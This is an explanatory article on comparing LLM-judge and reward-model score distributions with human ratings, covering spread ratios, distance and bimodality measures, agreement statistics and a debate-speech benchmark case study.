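# How the Score Distributions of LLM Judges and Reward Models Compare with Human Ratings

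## Judge scores, human ratings and the three kinds of spread

Language models now often stand in for human raters, scoring essays, debate speeches, summaries and the answers of other language models. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score or compare texts. Such a judge can rank texts roughly as people would but still use the scale quite differently. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 language models with downloadable weights score 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. Human raters had already scored the same essays on that scale. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores and 85% of the human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

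Comparing averages can miss this bunching. One of the 18 models, Kimi-K2.6, came within 0.01 points of the human mean and still bunched its scores like the rest. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the scores from their average, does show it. It works out to about 1.06 points for the human scores, and the median model's was 0.62 times as large, or about 0.66 points. That factor, the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human ratings, is the spread ratio. A ratio below 1 means the judge's scores are less spread out than the human ones.

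### How judges and reward models produce a number

Rangel and Davalos used a common set-up. They told each model to act as an expert essay rater and gave it the official scoring guide (the rubric) and one essay. The model had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 6 and a written reason, and a program then extracted the number. This is pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each text on its own. In pairwise scoring, the judge gets two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie.

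Pairwise comparison and individual scoring can give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested both on 29 pairs of good answers, with two small OpenAI models as judges. The models regularly picked winners, even though their scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. A pairwise verdict is therefore a poor measure of how far apart two texts are.

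A reward model is trained on human judgments to score a text with a number, without a written verdict. Developers usually then train another model to raise that score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) build theirs by adding one layer to a language model. The layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or a piece of one). Many reward models learn from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The usual training rule, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not affect training. A score of −3 from such a model is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and the spread of its scores can be compared with that of human ratings only after both are put on a common scale. Wang and colleagues also train regression reward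 models, which learn to predict the human rating itself, from 0 to 4, and therefore use the human scale.

### How human ratings become one label

Human ratings also depend on how they are collected. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, use 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 experienced annotators, who marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the speech was a good opening speech for its side. Datasets usually have fewer annotators per item. In nine of the ten datasets that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) gathered for *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, an item had between two and six annotators on average. Those annotators often disagree. In one of the ten, a set of prompts that people rated for quality from 1 to 5, two raters of the same prompt differed by 0.84 points on average.

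Researchers then usually reduce the ratings to one label per text, in different ways. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, take the median. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, take the mean and round it to a whole level, rounding halves up. Wang and colleagues collect three to five preference judgments per pair of responses, keep the three that are closest together and round their mean.

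The distribution of human scores depends on how the ratings are combined. Ratings of 1, 4 and 4 have a median of 4 but a mean of 3. In the learner essays that Rao and Callison-Burch use, 46.8% of the labels fell exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding up raised the average label by nearly a quarter of a point. Wang and colleagues go further and drop pairs on which even the three closest raters differ widely, as well as pairs whose mean rounds to zero, which leaves relatively clear cases. Anyone who compares a judge with "the human distribution" needs to know which of these procedures produced it.

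### Between texts, between raters, between runs

Scores in a dataset vary for three reasons. Texts differ in quality, raters of the same text disagree, and an LLM judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. Runs can differ because a language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures these sources of spread for several language models judging essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The essays are scored from 0 to 1,000, and the figures here are standard deviations, converted from variances. Differences among the essays and their set topics contributed about 121 points. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed about 64, and their disagreements about particular essays about 59. Scores from repeated runs of the same judge on the same essay varied by about 43.

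Ten runs of one judge are not equivalent to a panel of ten raters. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares repeated runs of a single judge with scores from three different judge models for the same outputs. Depending on the criterion, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 between runs and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains that averaging over runs divides the run-to-run variance by the number of runs but does not reduce the variance due to the choice of model and the prompt's wording. In Kishore's simulated ratings, using five runs instead of one raised the share of variance that reflected the texts, after setting aside overall strictness, from 0.74 to 0.78. Using one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

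Two kinds of distribution follow from this. The pooled distribution covers the scores of all the texts in a set, as in the essay figures above. The per-text distribution covers the scores that different raters, or repeated runs of one judge, give to a single text. Either can be unimodal, with one peak, or bimodal, with two. Suppose that seven of 15 raters give a speech a 2 and the other eight give it a 4. The speech's per-text distribution is bimodal, but in a pooled distribution of averages it appears as 3.07, close to 3, which no rater gave. Distributions of the same width can also differ in shape. A set of 100 twos and 100 fours has two peaks and a standard deviation of 1. A set of 15 ones, 40 twos, 90 threes, 40 fours and 15 fives has the same standard deviation but a single peak, so the spread ratio between the two sets is 1 despite their different shapes.

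### What averaging does to the human side

An average of 15 ratings reaches 5 only if all 15 raters give a 5. Averaging therefore empties the ends of the scale, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. If raters err independently of one another, and *k* of them rate each text, then

variance of the averages = variance between texts + (variance between raters of one text) ÷ *k*

The numbers in this example are invented but ordinary for a scale from 1 to 5. Text quality has a standard deviation of 0.7, different raters' scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 1.0, and a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.75.

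| Ratings averaged per text | Standard deviation of the human figures | Spread ratio of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The judge's scores are the same in every row, but their spread looks far too narrow compared with individual ratings and just right compared with averages of 15 ratings. Averaging over more raters would narrow the human spread a little further, but never below 0.7, the spread of the texts themselves.

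Real data show the reversal too. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, asked 247 people and 23 language models how far each of 1,580 associations, such as one between a gender and a type of job, reinforces a harmful stereotype. In single ratings, the models used the top score of 5 less often than people did, in 1.7% of cases against 5.2%. After the ratings of each association were averaged, the models had the wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.76 against 0.59, a spread ratio of about 1.3. Much of the spread in the single human ratings came from disagreement about the same association, which averaging removed. The standard deviation within an association averaged 1.00 for people and 0.61 for models.

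Which human distribution a judge should match depends on what the judge is for, but the common error measures favour the distribution of mean ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge, as measured by squared distance from the raters, returns each text's mean rating. Its scores will therefore spread less than individual ratings do. A judge that is unsure of the mean does better by moving its score toward the overall average, an effect called shrinkage. Agreement figures have a similar mismatch, which He and colleagues criticise. Studies test the judge against a smoothed label but test people against one another's single ratings, which makes the judge look better than it should. It is safer to compare one judge score with one person's rating, or averages with averages.

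### When a narrow distribution is correct

A judge should give similar scores to texts that are about equally good. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of strong answers, and their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge that gave these answers only 9s and 10s would not be scoring them wrongly.

When the texts are similar, this also distorts figures that seem to describe the judge. Yagubyan ran each judge 50 times on every answer and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs, compared with only about 8% for the ENEM essays. Yagubyan's judges were less consistent, but by much less than those percentages suggest. Their scores moved by about 0.6 points between runs on a scale from 1 to 10, or 7% of its length, compared with 4% for the ENEM judges. The jump from 8% to 44.7% is due more to how similar Yagubyan's answers were. If their quality had varied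 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same run-to-run noise would have made up 8% of the variance.

Zhu (2026) isolates the effect by simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. A simulated judge checks short answers against a list of ten points and has an error rate of 4.72%. As the answers go from very similar to very different, a standard reliability coefficient for the judge's verdicts rises from 0.01 to 0.68, even though the error rate stays the same.

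The width of a judge's score distribution is meaningful only relative to a reference. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes this point explicitly and divides the judge's range by the human range. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares the standard deviations of the judge and human scores, as the spread ratio does. Rangel and Davalos's judges fail by that standard because people found real differences among the same essays.

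### Where the shape matters in use

Bunched scores produce ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had judges score pairs of responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied the two in 42.5%. This is a serious problem for anyone who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because a tie leaves the choice to chance.

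Whether an essay reaches a pass mark depends on score placement, meaning where on the scale a judge puts its scores, regardless of how it ranks the essays. Human raters gave 72 of Rangel and Davalos's 1,000 essays a 5 or a 6. The median model gave a matching score to 3% of those, or about two essays. A school that set its honours mark at 5 and replaced its raters with such a model would award almost no honours, even if the model ranked the essays perfectly.

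Comparisons between batches have the same problem. On the *MÖVE* criterion for how faithful an answer is to its sources, the mean score for the same outputs was 0.898 from Mistral-Large-3 and 0.823 from GPT-4o Mini. A team that switched from one judge to the other between batches would report a change of 0.075 even if the texts were equally faithful. Using the same product throughout only partly prevents this because, as Kishore warns, companies update their models without notice.

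The shape also matters when developers use the scores for training, which Rao and Callison-Burch list as a use alongside benchmarks. In one common method, the developer samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them and trains the model toward those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets a 4, the model learns nothing from the group. If one answer gets a 5 and the rest get 4s, the model learns from that answer, but if the judge's scores vary between runs as those of Yagubyan's judges do, the extra point may be due to chance.

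## Measures for comparing two score distributions

A small invented example makes the measures easier to follow. People and an LLM judge each score the same 100 texts from 1 to 5:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts given this score by people | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Texts given this score by the judge | 0 | 5 | 25 | 60 | 10 |

The human ratings peak at 1 and 5, and the judge's scores peak only at 4. Both rows are pooled distributions, so they show how often each score occurs but not which texts received it. The following measures can all be calculated from these two rows alone.

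| Measure | People | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.25 | 3.75 | gap of 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 1.51 | 0.70 | spread ratio of 0.46 |
| Total variation distance | | | 0.50 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | | | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | | | 0.90 |
| Excess kurtosis | −1.4 | 0.3 | |
| Sarle's bimodality coefficient | 0.67 | 0.37 | |

The judge's mean score is half a point higher than the human mean, and the spread ratio shows that its scores are less than half as spread out as the human ones. Neither figure shows that the human scores form two clusters or that the judge never gives a 1.

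### Distances between the two distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. Here the differences are 20, 10, 10, 40 and 20, so half their sum is 50 texts, a distance of 0.50. At least half of the judge's scores would have to change for its row to match the human one. The measure ignores the order of the scores, so confusing a 5 with a 4 counts the same as confusing it with a 1.

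The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance takes the order of the scores into account. It compares the share of texts at or below each score and keeps the largest difference. People scored 35 of the 100 texts at 2 or less, and the judge scored only 5 that low, a difference of 0.30. This is also the largest error in the pass rate that the judge could cause at any pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, people would pass 65 texts and the judge would pass 95. But the measure ignores the differences at the other scores.

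The Wasserstein-1 distance is the sum of those differences, 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90. Sorting both sets of scores from lowest to highest, pairing them in that order and averaging the distances within the pairs gives the same number. The judge's scores would have to move by at least 0.90 points on average to reproduce the human row.

Wasserstein-1 is well suited to ordered scales because it accounts for how far scores move. Suppose one judge copies the human row but turns 20 of the 5s into 4s, and another turns 20 of them into 1s. Total variation and Kolmogorov-Smirnov are 0.20 for both judges. Wasserstein-1 is 0.20 for the judge that missed by one point and 0.80 for the judge that missed by four.

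The Wasserstein-1 distance is never smaller than the gap between the means, but it can be much larger. If the judge in the main example subtracted half a point from every score, its mean would equal the human mean, but the distance would still be 0.90 because the distributions would still differ in width and shape.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* gives a further reason to prefer Wasserstein distance to Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory. Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and it can be infinite when one distribution has no scores at a value the other uses. In the example, it is infinite when the human distribution comes first, because people gave 20 texts a 1 and the judge gave none.

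Wasserstein-1 assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Its value also depends on the length of the scale, so interpreting it requires a reference value. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, uses the distance between two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which was 0.090 on average. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that runs locally, was 0.044 from Claude and 0.095 from GPT, so its distance from each commercial judge was similar to or smaller than the distance between them. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, propose also using the sorted pairing to correct scores.

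### One peak or two

A distance between two distributions can show that they differ, but not whether either has two peaks. Three statistics are commonly used to detect two peaks, but all of them work poorly on a five-point scale.

Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which is the value for a normal distribution. It is low when much of the distribution lies at both ends, as with the human ratings (−1.4), and high when the distribution has a tall centre and a few distant values. Kurtosis does not measure width, although some researchers read a high value as a sign of score concentration because of the tall centre. A judge that gave fifty 3s and fifty 4s and a judge that gave fifty 1s and fifty 5s would both have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

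Kurtosis can also miss two peaks of unequal size. If a judge gave 21 texts a 2 and 79 texts a 4, the scores would have an excess kurtosis of 0.03, almost the same as a bell curve's 0. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* reports the same problem in simulated protein data and drops kurtosis from its method for this reason.

Sarle's bimodality coefficient combines kurtosis with skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is:

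bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) ÷ (excess kurtosis + 3)

A continuous uniform distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and users take anything higher as a hint of two peaks. The human ratings have a skewness of −0.25 and a coefficient of 0.67. The judge's scores have a skewness of −0.50 and a coefficient of 0.37. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) gives a version corrected for sample size, which lowers the two coefficients to 0.63 and 0.36.

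The coefficient classifies this example correctly, but skewness can raise it even when a distribution has only one peak. Pfister and colleagues constructed a skewed distribution with one peak that had a higher coefficient than a similar distribution with two. Lenient judges often produce skewed distributions. For example, eighty 5s, twelve 4s, five 3s, two 2s and one 1 have a single peak and a coefficient of 0.79. Even a judge that used all five scores equally often would get 0.59, which is higher than the value for a continuous uniform distribution because the scores are discrete. The coefficient also has no known sampling distribution, so it cannot be used for a significance test.

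*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduces a test of whether a distribution has more than one peak. The test compares the cumulative distribution of the scores, which is the share of scores at or below each value, with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. A larger dip is stronger evidence against a single peak.

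Ties can inflate the dip because the definition of a one-peaked distribution in MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015) allows many texts to share exactly the same score only at the peak. Everywhere else the distribution must be smooth, and a smooth curve misses a sudden jump by at least half the jump's height. The judge's sixty 4s can form the peak, but its twenty-five 3s are then a jump of 0.25, which gives a dip of 0.125. For the human ratings, the thirty 5s can form the peak, and the next largest jumps, of 0.20, give a dip of 0.10. The judge's one-peaked scores therefore have a larger dip than the two-peaked human ratings.

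Both values would also count as highly significant. The dip depends only on the share of texts at each score, so it would be the same for 200 texts with the same shares. For a sample of that size, *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* gives a 5% critical value of 0.037. Such thresholds come from samples without ties. The R software described in Maechler's *Package {diptest}*, for example, draws these samples from a continuous uniform distribution. On whole-number scores, the test therefore mostly detects that the scores are whole numbers. It is safer with finer scores, such as averages over many raters.

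Pfister and colleagues advise using the bimodality coefficient and the dip test together, and looking at the distribution when the two disagree. When there are only five possible scores, it is simplest to report the share of ratings at each score.

### The same distribution on the wrong texts

Shuffling the judge's scores among the texts would not change any of the measures so far. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also warns that similar distributions do not show that two judges agree on individual responses. The next table assigns the judge's 100 scores to the texts in different ways and adds two other judges for comparison. Pearson's correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human rating of the same text.

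| Judge | Wasserstein-1 | *r* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example's scores, in the human order | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| The example's scores, shuffled | 0.90 | 0 on average | 3.03 on average |
| The example's scores, in reverse order | 0.90 | −0.79 | 4.70 |
| The exact human shares, shuffled | 0 | 0 on average | 4.58 on average |
| A 3 for every text | 1.35 | undefined | 2.35 |

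A judge that assigned the human scores to texts at random would reproduce the human distribution exactly. Its squared error would be higher than that of a judge that gave every text a 3, because the random 1s and 5s would often go to texts that humans rated at the opposite end of the scale. A matching distribution is therefore useful only when the scores also go to the right texts.

In the first row, the texts that people rated lowest get the judge's lowest scores, and so on up the scale. Even so, *r* is only 0.82. The judge gives a 4 to sixty texts whose human ratings run from 2 to 5, so its scores cannot rise in a straight line with the human ratings. Bunching therefore limits the correlation even when the order is as good as the judge's scores allow.

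### Measures that use pairs of scores

Measures of agreement use the pair of scores that each text received. Only some of them are affected by where the scores fall on the scale and how spread out they are. The values below are for the judge that ranks the texts in the same order as the human ratings do.

| Measure | Value | Changes if the judge adds a constant? | Changes if the judge stretches its scores? |
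|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 0.82 | no | no |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.75 | no | no |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.62 | no | yes |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.57 | yes | yes |
| Lin's concordance | 0.57 | yes | yes |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 | yes | yes |

Kendall's tau measures rank agreement by comparing how many pairs of texts the judge and people put in the same order with how many they put in the opposite order. Of the 4,950 possible pairs in the example, 2,500 are in the same order and none are in the opposite order. In the rest, the judge, the people or both gave the two texts the same score. The tau-b version adjusts for ties but is still below 1 when one side ties texts that the other separates. Stretching the judge's scores would not change tau, but bunching them onto fewer values usually would.

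Kappa compares agreement with what chance would produce. The ordinary version counts only exact matches. The judge matches the human rating on 30 texts, and shuffled scores would match on 19.5 on average, so kappa is (0.30 − 0.195) ÷ (1 − 0.195), or 0.13. That is harsh on a judge that is often only one point off. The quadratic weighted version penalises each miss by its square:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ mean squared error expected after shuffling)

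In the example this is 1 − 1.30 ÷ 3.025, or 0.57. Lin's concordance gives the same value by dividing twice the covariance (*r* times the two standard deviations) by the sum of the two variances plus the squared difference between the means. Any difference in mean or spread enlarges the divisor and lowers the result.

The intraclass correlation has several versions, and a reported value is ambiguous unless the paper names the one it used. The consistency version excludes the difference between the means, so a judge's overall strictness does not lower the coefficient. The absolute agreement version includes that difference and is nearly identical to Lin's concordance correlation coefficient in large samples.

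Kappa changes when a judge's scores shift up or down the scale and tau does not, so the two can rank the same judges differently, as they do for the debate speeches in the next section. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings but a kappa of only 0.45.

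They also tested 54 real judges on 1,994 answers, each scored by three experts. Of these judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a kappa test, which required a judge to agree with the experts at least about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801.

The drop from 36 to 27 comes partly from how the two tests were set up, not just from strictness or leniency. Han and colleagues compute the correlation with the average of three people's ratings, but kappa with one person's ratings at a time. The pass mark for kappa also depends on the spread among just three pairs of experts. Twenty-nine judges would have passed if the allowed gap had been 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1.

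Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea of kappa to any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. He et al. use it to avoid comparing a judge with a smoothed label. They treat the judge as one more rater, compute alpha between it and each person in turn, and compare the average with the average alpha between pairs of people.

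### Where the squared error comes from

Mean squared error splits into a part due to placement, a part due to spread and a part due to imperfect correlation. The average of any squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance. Applied to the differences between judge and human scores, this gives

mean squared error = (mean gap)² + variance of the differences

The variance of a difference depends on both standard deviations (SD) and on the correlation:

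variance of the differences = SD(judge)² + SD(human)² − 2 · *r* · SD(judge) · SD(human)

Adding and subtracting 2 · SD(judge) · SD(human) completes the square:

mean squared error = (mean gap)² + (SD gap)² + 2 · SD(judge) · SD(human) · (1 − *r*)

The identity is exact when the standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of texts, as they are throughout the example. For the judge whose scores follow the human order, the parts are 0.25 for placement, 0.66 for spread and 0.39 for correlation, which add up to 1.30. About half of this judge's error comes from its narrow spread. Shuffling its scores would leave the placement and spread parts unchanged and raise the correlation part to 2.11.

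It would be a mistake to conclude that the judge should simply match the human spread. The judge's standard deviation also appears in the correlation part, so widening the scores of an imperfect judge magnifies its mistakes. With *r* held fixed, the error is smallest when

SD(judge) = *r* · SD(human)

The spread ratio that minimizes squared error is therefore *r*, which expresses the shrinkage as a number. At a correlation of 0.82, the judge in the example should have a standard deviation of about 1.24, compared with its actual 0.70 and the human 1.51. If its correlation were only 0.46, its current standard deviation of 0.70 would be the best one. By this criterion, a spread ratio below 1 is a fault only to the extent that it falls below the correlation.

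### Modelling the quality behind the scores

Agreement figures do not show why raters disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, address this with a Bayesian regression for autograders, their term for LLM judges. They assume that each score comes from a position on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide that scale into the visible scores, so a position between the third and fourth cutpoints produces a 4. The simplest version is

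log-odds that the score is *j* or lower = cutpoint *j* − (overall level + grader's offset)

A positive offset makes high scores more likely. Other terms can represent the text, its length, the model that wrote it, or a grader's tendency to score particular texts unusually high or low. Because the method is Bayesian, every estimate comes with a range of plausible values. A researcher can use a single analysis to examine both whether the judge is stricter than people and which of two models writes better answers.

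Dubois and colleagues give an example with simulated scores from 1 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was below zero, which looks like severe disagreement. After they removed each grader's estimated offset, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement was a constant difference in strictness. Because the scores are simulated, the example doesn't show how often real judges differ in this way.

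An offset alone cannot describe bunching, because it shifts all scores in the same direction. The invented judge gives fewer scores of 1 to 3 than people do (30 against 50), which suggests a positive offset, but it also gives fewer 5s (10 against 30), which suggests a negative one. A regression with the same cutpoints for all graders and only a separate offset for each would show a moderate difference in strictness but not the narrow spread. To capture the spread, the model would need separate cutpoints for the judge or a term for how strongly its scores depend on quality.

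*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* includes such terms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here a text's hidden quality takes the place of ability, and slightly different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of questions. The researchers make these versions by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms. The probability of a score of at least *k* is

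P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold *k*)))

The threshold is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a *k* or higher. Discrimination measures how steeply that probability rises around the threshold. All versions of the prompt share one quality estimate per text, so a difference between versions counts as an effect of the prompt.

The researchers then compare the judge with people using two measures. The first is the range ratio. They subtract the median estimated quality of the texts with the judge's lowest score from that of the texts with its highest score, then divide this difference by the same difference for people. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of quality estimates.

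The range ratio is easy to misread, and the paper describes it inconsistently. It calls a judge with a ratio below 1 "hypersensitive" and one with a ratio above 1 "insensitive". Those labels fit the formula, because a low ratio means that a small difference in quality is enough to move the judge from its lowest score to its highest. But the paper also describes a low ratio as a failure to distinguish texts and a high ratio as an exaggeration of their differences, which reverses the two meanings.

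A judge that rarely uses the ends of its scale will tend to have a high range ratio, as the invented example shows. The judge gives its lowest score, a 2, to the worst 5 texts and its highest to the best 10. If quality follows a bell curve and the estimates are perfect, the medians of those two groups are 3.60 standard deviations apart. People give their lowest score to 20 texts and their highest to 30, and the medians of their groups are only 2.32 apart. The range ratio is therefore 1.56, although the spread ratio is 0.46.

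Across seven judges and 20 criteria for summaries, dialogue, general answers and images, the ratio ranged from 0.86 to 4.40 and was above 1 in 136 of 140 cases. The paper concludes that LLM judges perceive quality differences more broadly than people do. But judges that bunch their scores in the middle would likely produce the same ratios.

The Wasserstein distances ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. The paper treats a large distance with a range ratio near 1 as a sign of leniency or strictness. This is also doubtful, because its method centres estimated quality near 0 with a standard deviation near 1 for every judge. If a judge added a point to every score, the change would therefore appear mostly in its thresholds and hardly affect the distance.

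### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these measures has a natural passing score, because human raters also disagree with one another. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues uses that disagreement as the standard. It sets aside one human rater and checks whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters of each text. For numerical ratings, closeness is measured by root mean squared distance.

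Suppose three people rate a text 2, 4 and 5, and the judge rates it 4. The test sets aside the third person and compares that person's rating and the judge's with the other two. The root-mean-square distance is 1.41 for the judge and 2.24 for the person, so the judge wins on this text. The test repeats this for every text and every rater, and a tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats a rater if its share of wins is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

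Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed their test with some form of prompt on nine of ten datasets. Their most instructive result concerns SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that three experts scored on four aspects. Of the six models tested, Mistral-v3 had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest average probability of doing at least as well as a human rater (0.62). Mistral ranked so differently on the two measures because of one aspect, factual consistency. The experts scored this aspect 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral gave 5s about as often, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time.

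A judge could therefore look good on that aspect by matching the human distribution, even if it could barely tell the summaries apart. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass there because of ties, and they propose giving more weight to texts with rare labels. Mistral still failed the test on the four aspects combined.

The original test requires enough ratings from each identifiable person, which many datasets lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and a small panel of human ratings for each, then replaces one rating per text with the judge's. The judge passes only if there is statistically significant evidence that the swap lowers Krippendorff's alpha by less than a set margin. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so if the human panels have an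 alpha of 0.60, it may fall to 0.56. Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge that always answered 5 should fail wherever people agree on which texts deserve lower scores.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The figure rose to 95 when each judge used the best of five prompting methods, although picking the best result somewhat overstates the judges' performance. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. A judge that passes preserves what the raters have in common but does not necessarily reproduce their spread, and the test can favour a judge whose scores vary less than any person's.

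## Debate speeches and short arguments rated by people and by LLM judges

LLM judges sometimes score good and bad texts further apart than people do. In the debate speech benchmark of Sternlicht and colleagues, the stronger judges ranked the speeches much as human raters did but gave the weak ones scores far below the human averages.

### How people and judges scored the speeches

The 631 speeches cover 76 topics and average about 614 words. Slonim and colleagues collected the speeches and their human ratings for a 2021 study of Project Debater, a system IBM built to debate people. The dataset includes transcripts of 152 speeches recorded by expert human debaters. The other 479 came from seven automated sources: Project Debater itself, a summarisation system, a system that retrieved arguments with a search tool, two that joined up arguments written by people, and two that used GPT-2, OpenAI's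 language model from 2019. Some of these automated speeches are barely coherent, such as one by GPT-2 that calls for a tax on fuels "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel".

The 15 crowd workers who rated each speech did not know where it came from. Slonim's team included deliberately poor speeches to catch careless raters, and Sternlicht and colleagues left those out of the benchmark. Sternlicht's team then gave 23 language models nearly the same instructions as the raters had received. The models ranged from Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and the test does not seem to have been repeated with newer models, which may behave differently.

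Sternlicht and colleagues measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau-c, a variant of tau for comparing a scale with few values to one with many. Against the average of the 15 human ratings, GPT-4.1 had the highest tau-c, at 0.66, and 14 other judges had at least 0.53. Qwen-2.5-7B reached only 0.38, and smaller models did worse. Larger or more capable models did not always agree better with the human ratings, since o3 scored 0.53, the same as Qwen-2.5-14B.

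The same strong judges scored speeches lower than people did, mainly the automated ones. Qwen-2.5-72B and the human raters both gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, but Qwen-2.5-72B gave the speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Its averages for the two sources were about 2.5 points apart, compared with a little more than half a point for the human raters.

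This is the opposite of the result for the school essays in Rangel and Davalos, where judges scored the worst texts too high. It counts against any general rule that LLM judges use a narrow range of scores. "Strict" is also a poor description of Qwen-72B, because adding two points to all its scores would bring the GPT-2 speeches into line with the human ratings but push the average for the experts' speeches to 6 on a five-point scale. A correction would have to compress the scores as well as raise them.

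### Why kappa and tau rank the judges differently

Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a much lower tau-c (0.40 against 0.59). Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B also appeared to beat GPT-4o on kappa, although GPT-4o had a tau-c of 0.65.

This can happen because kappa, unlike tau, depends on score placement. Sternlicht and colleagues observe that judges whose score distributions resembled the human one generally had better kappas, even when they ranked the speeches less well. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that single human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and that kappa is the quadratic weighted version:

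| Invented judge | Correlation with single ratings | Standard deviation | Mean, compared with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.0 | the same | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1 point lower | 0.28 |
| B, with 1 point added | 0.40 | 1.2 | the same | 0.39 |

Judge B follows the human ratings more closely but has the lower kappa because it scores a point too low. Llama-70B probably had a lower kappa than Llama-8B for the same reason.

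Two details of the method may have contributed to the reversal. To compute kappa, Sternlicht and colleagues took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person with the judge and measured the judge's agreement with the other, but they computed tau-c on all 631 speeches. The kappas are also noisy, as they acknowledge, because few pairs shared many speeches.

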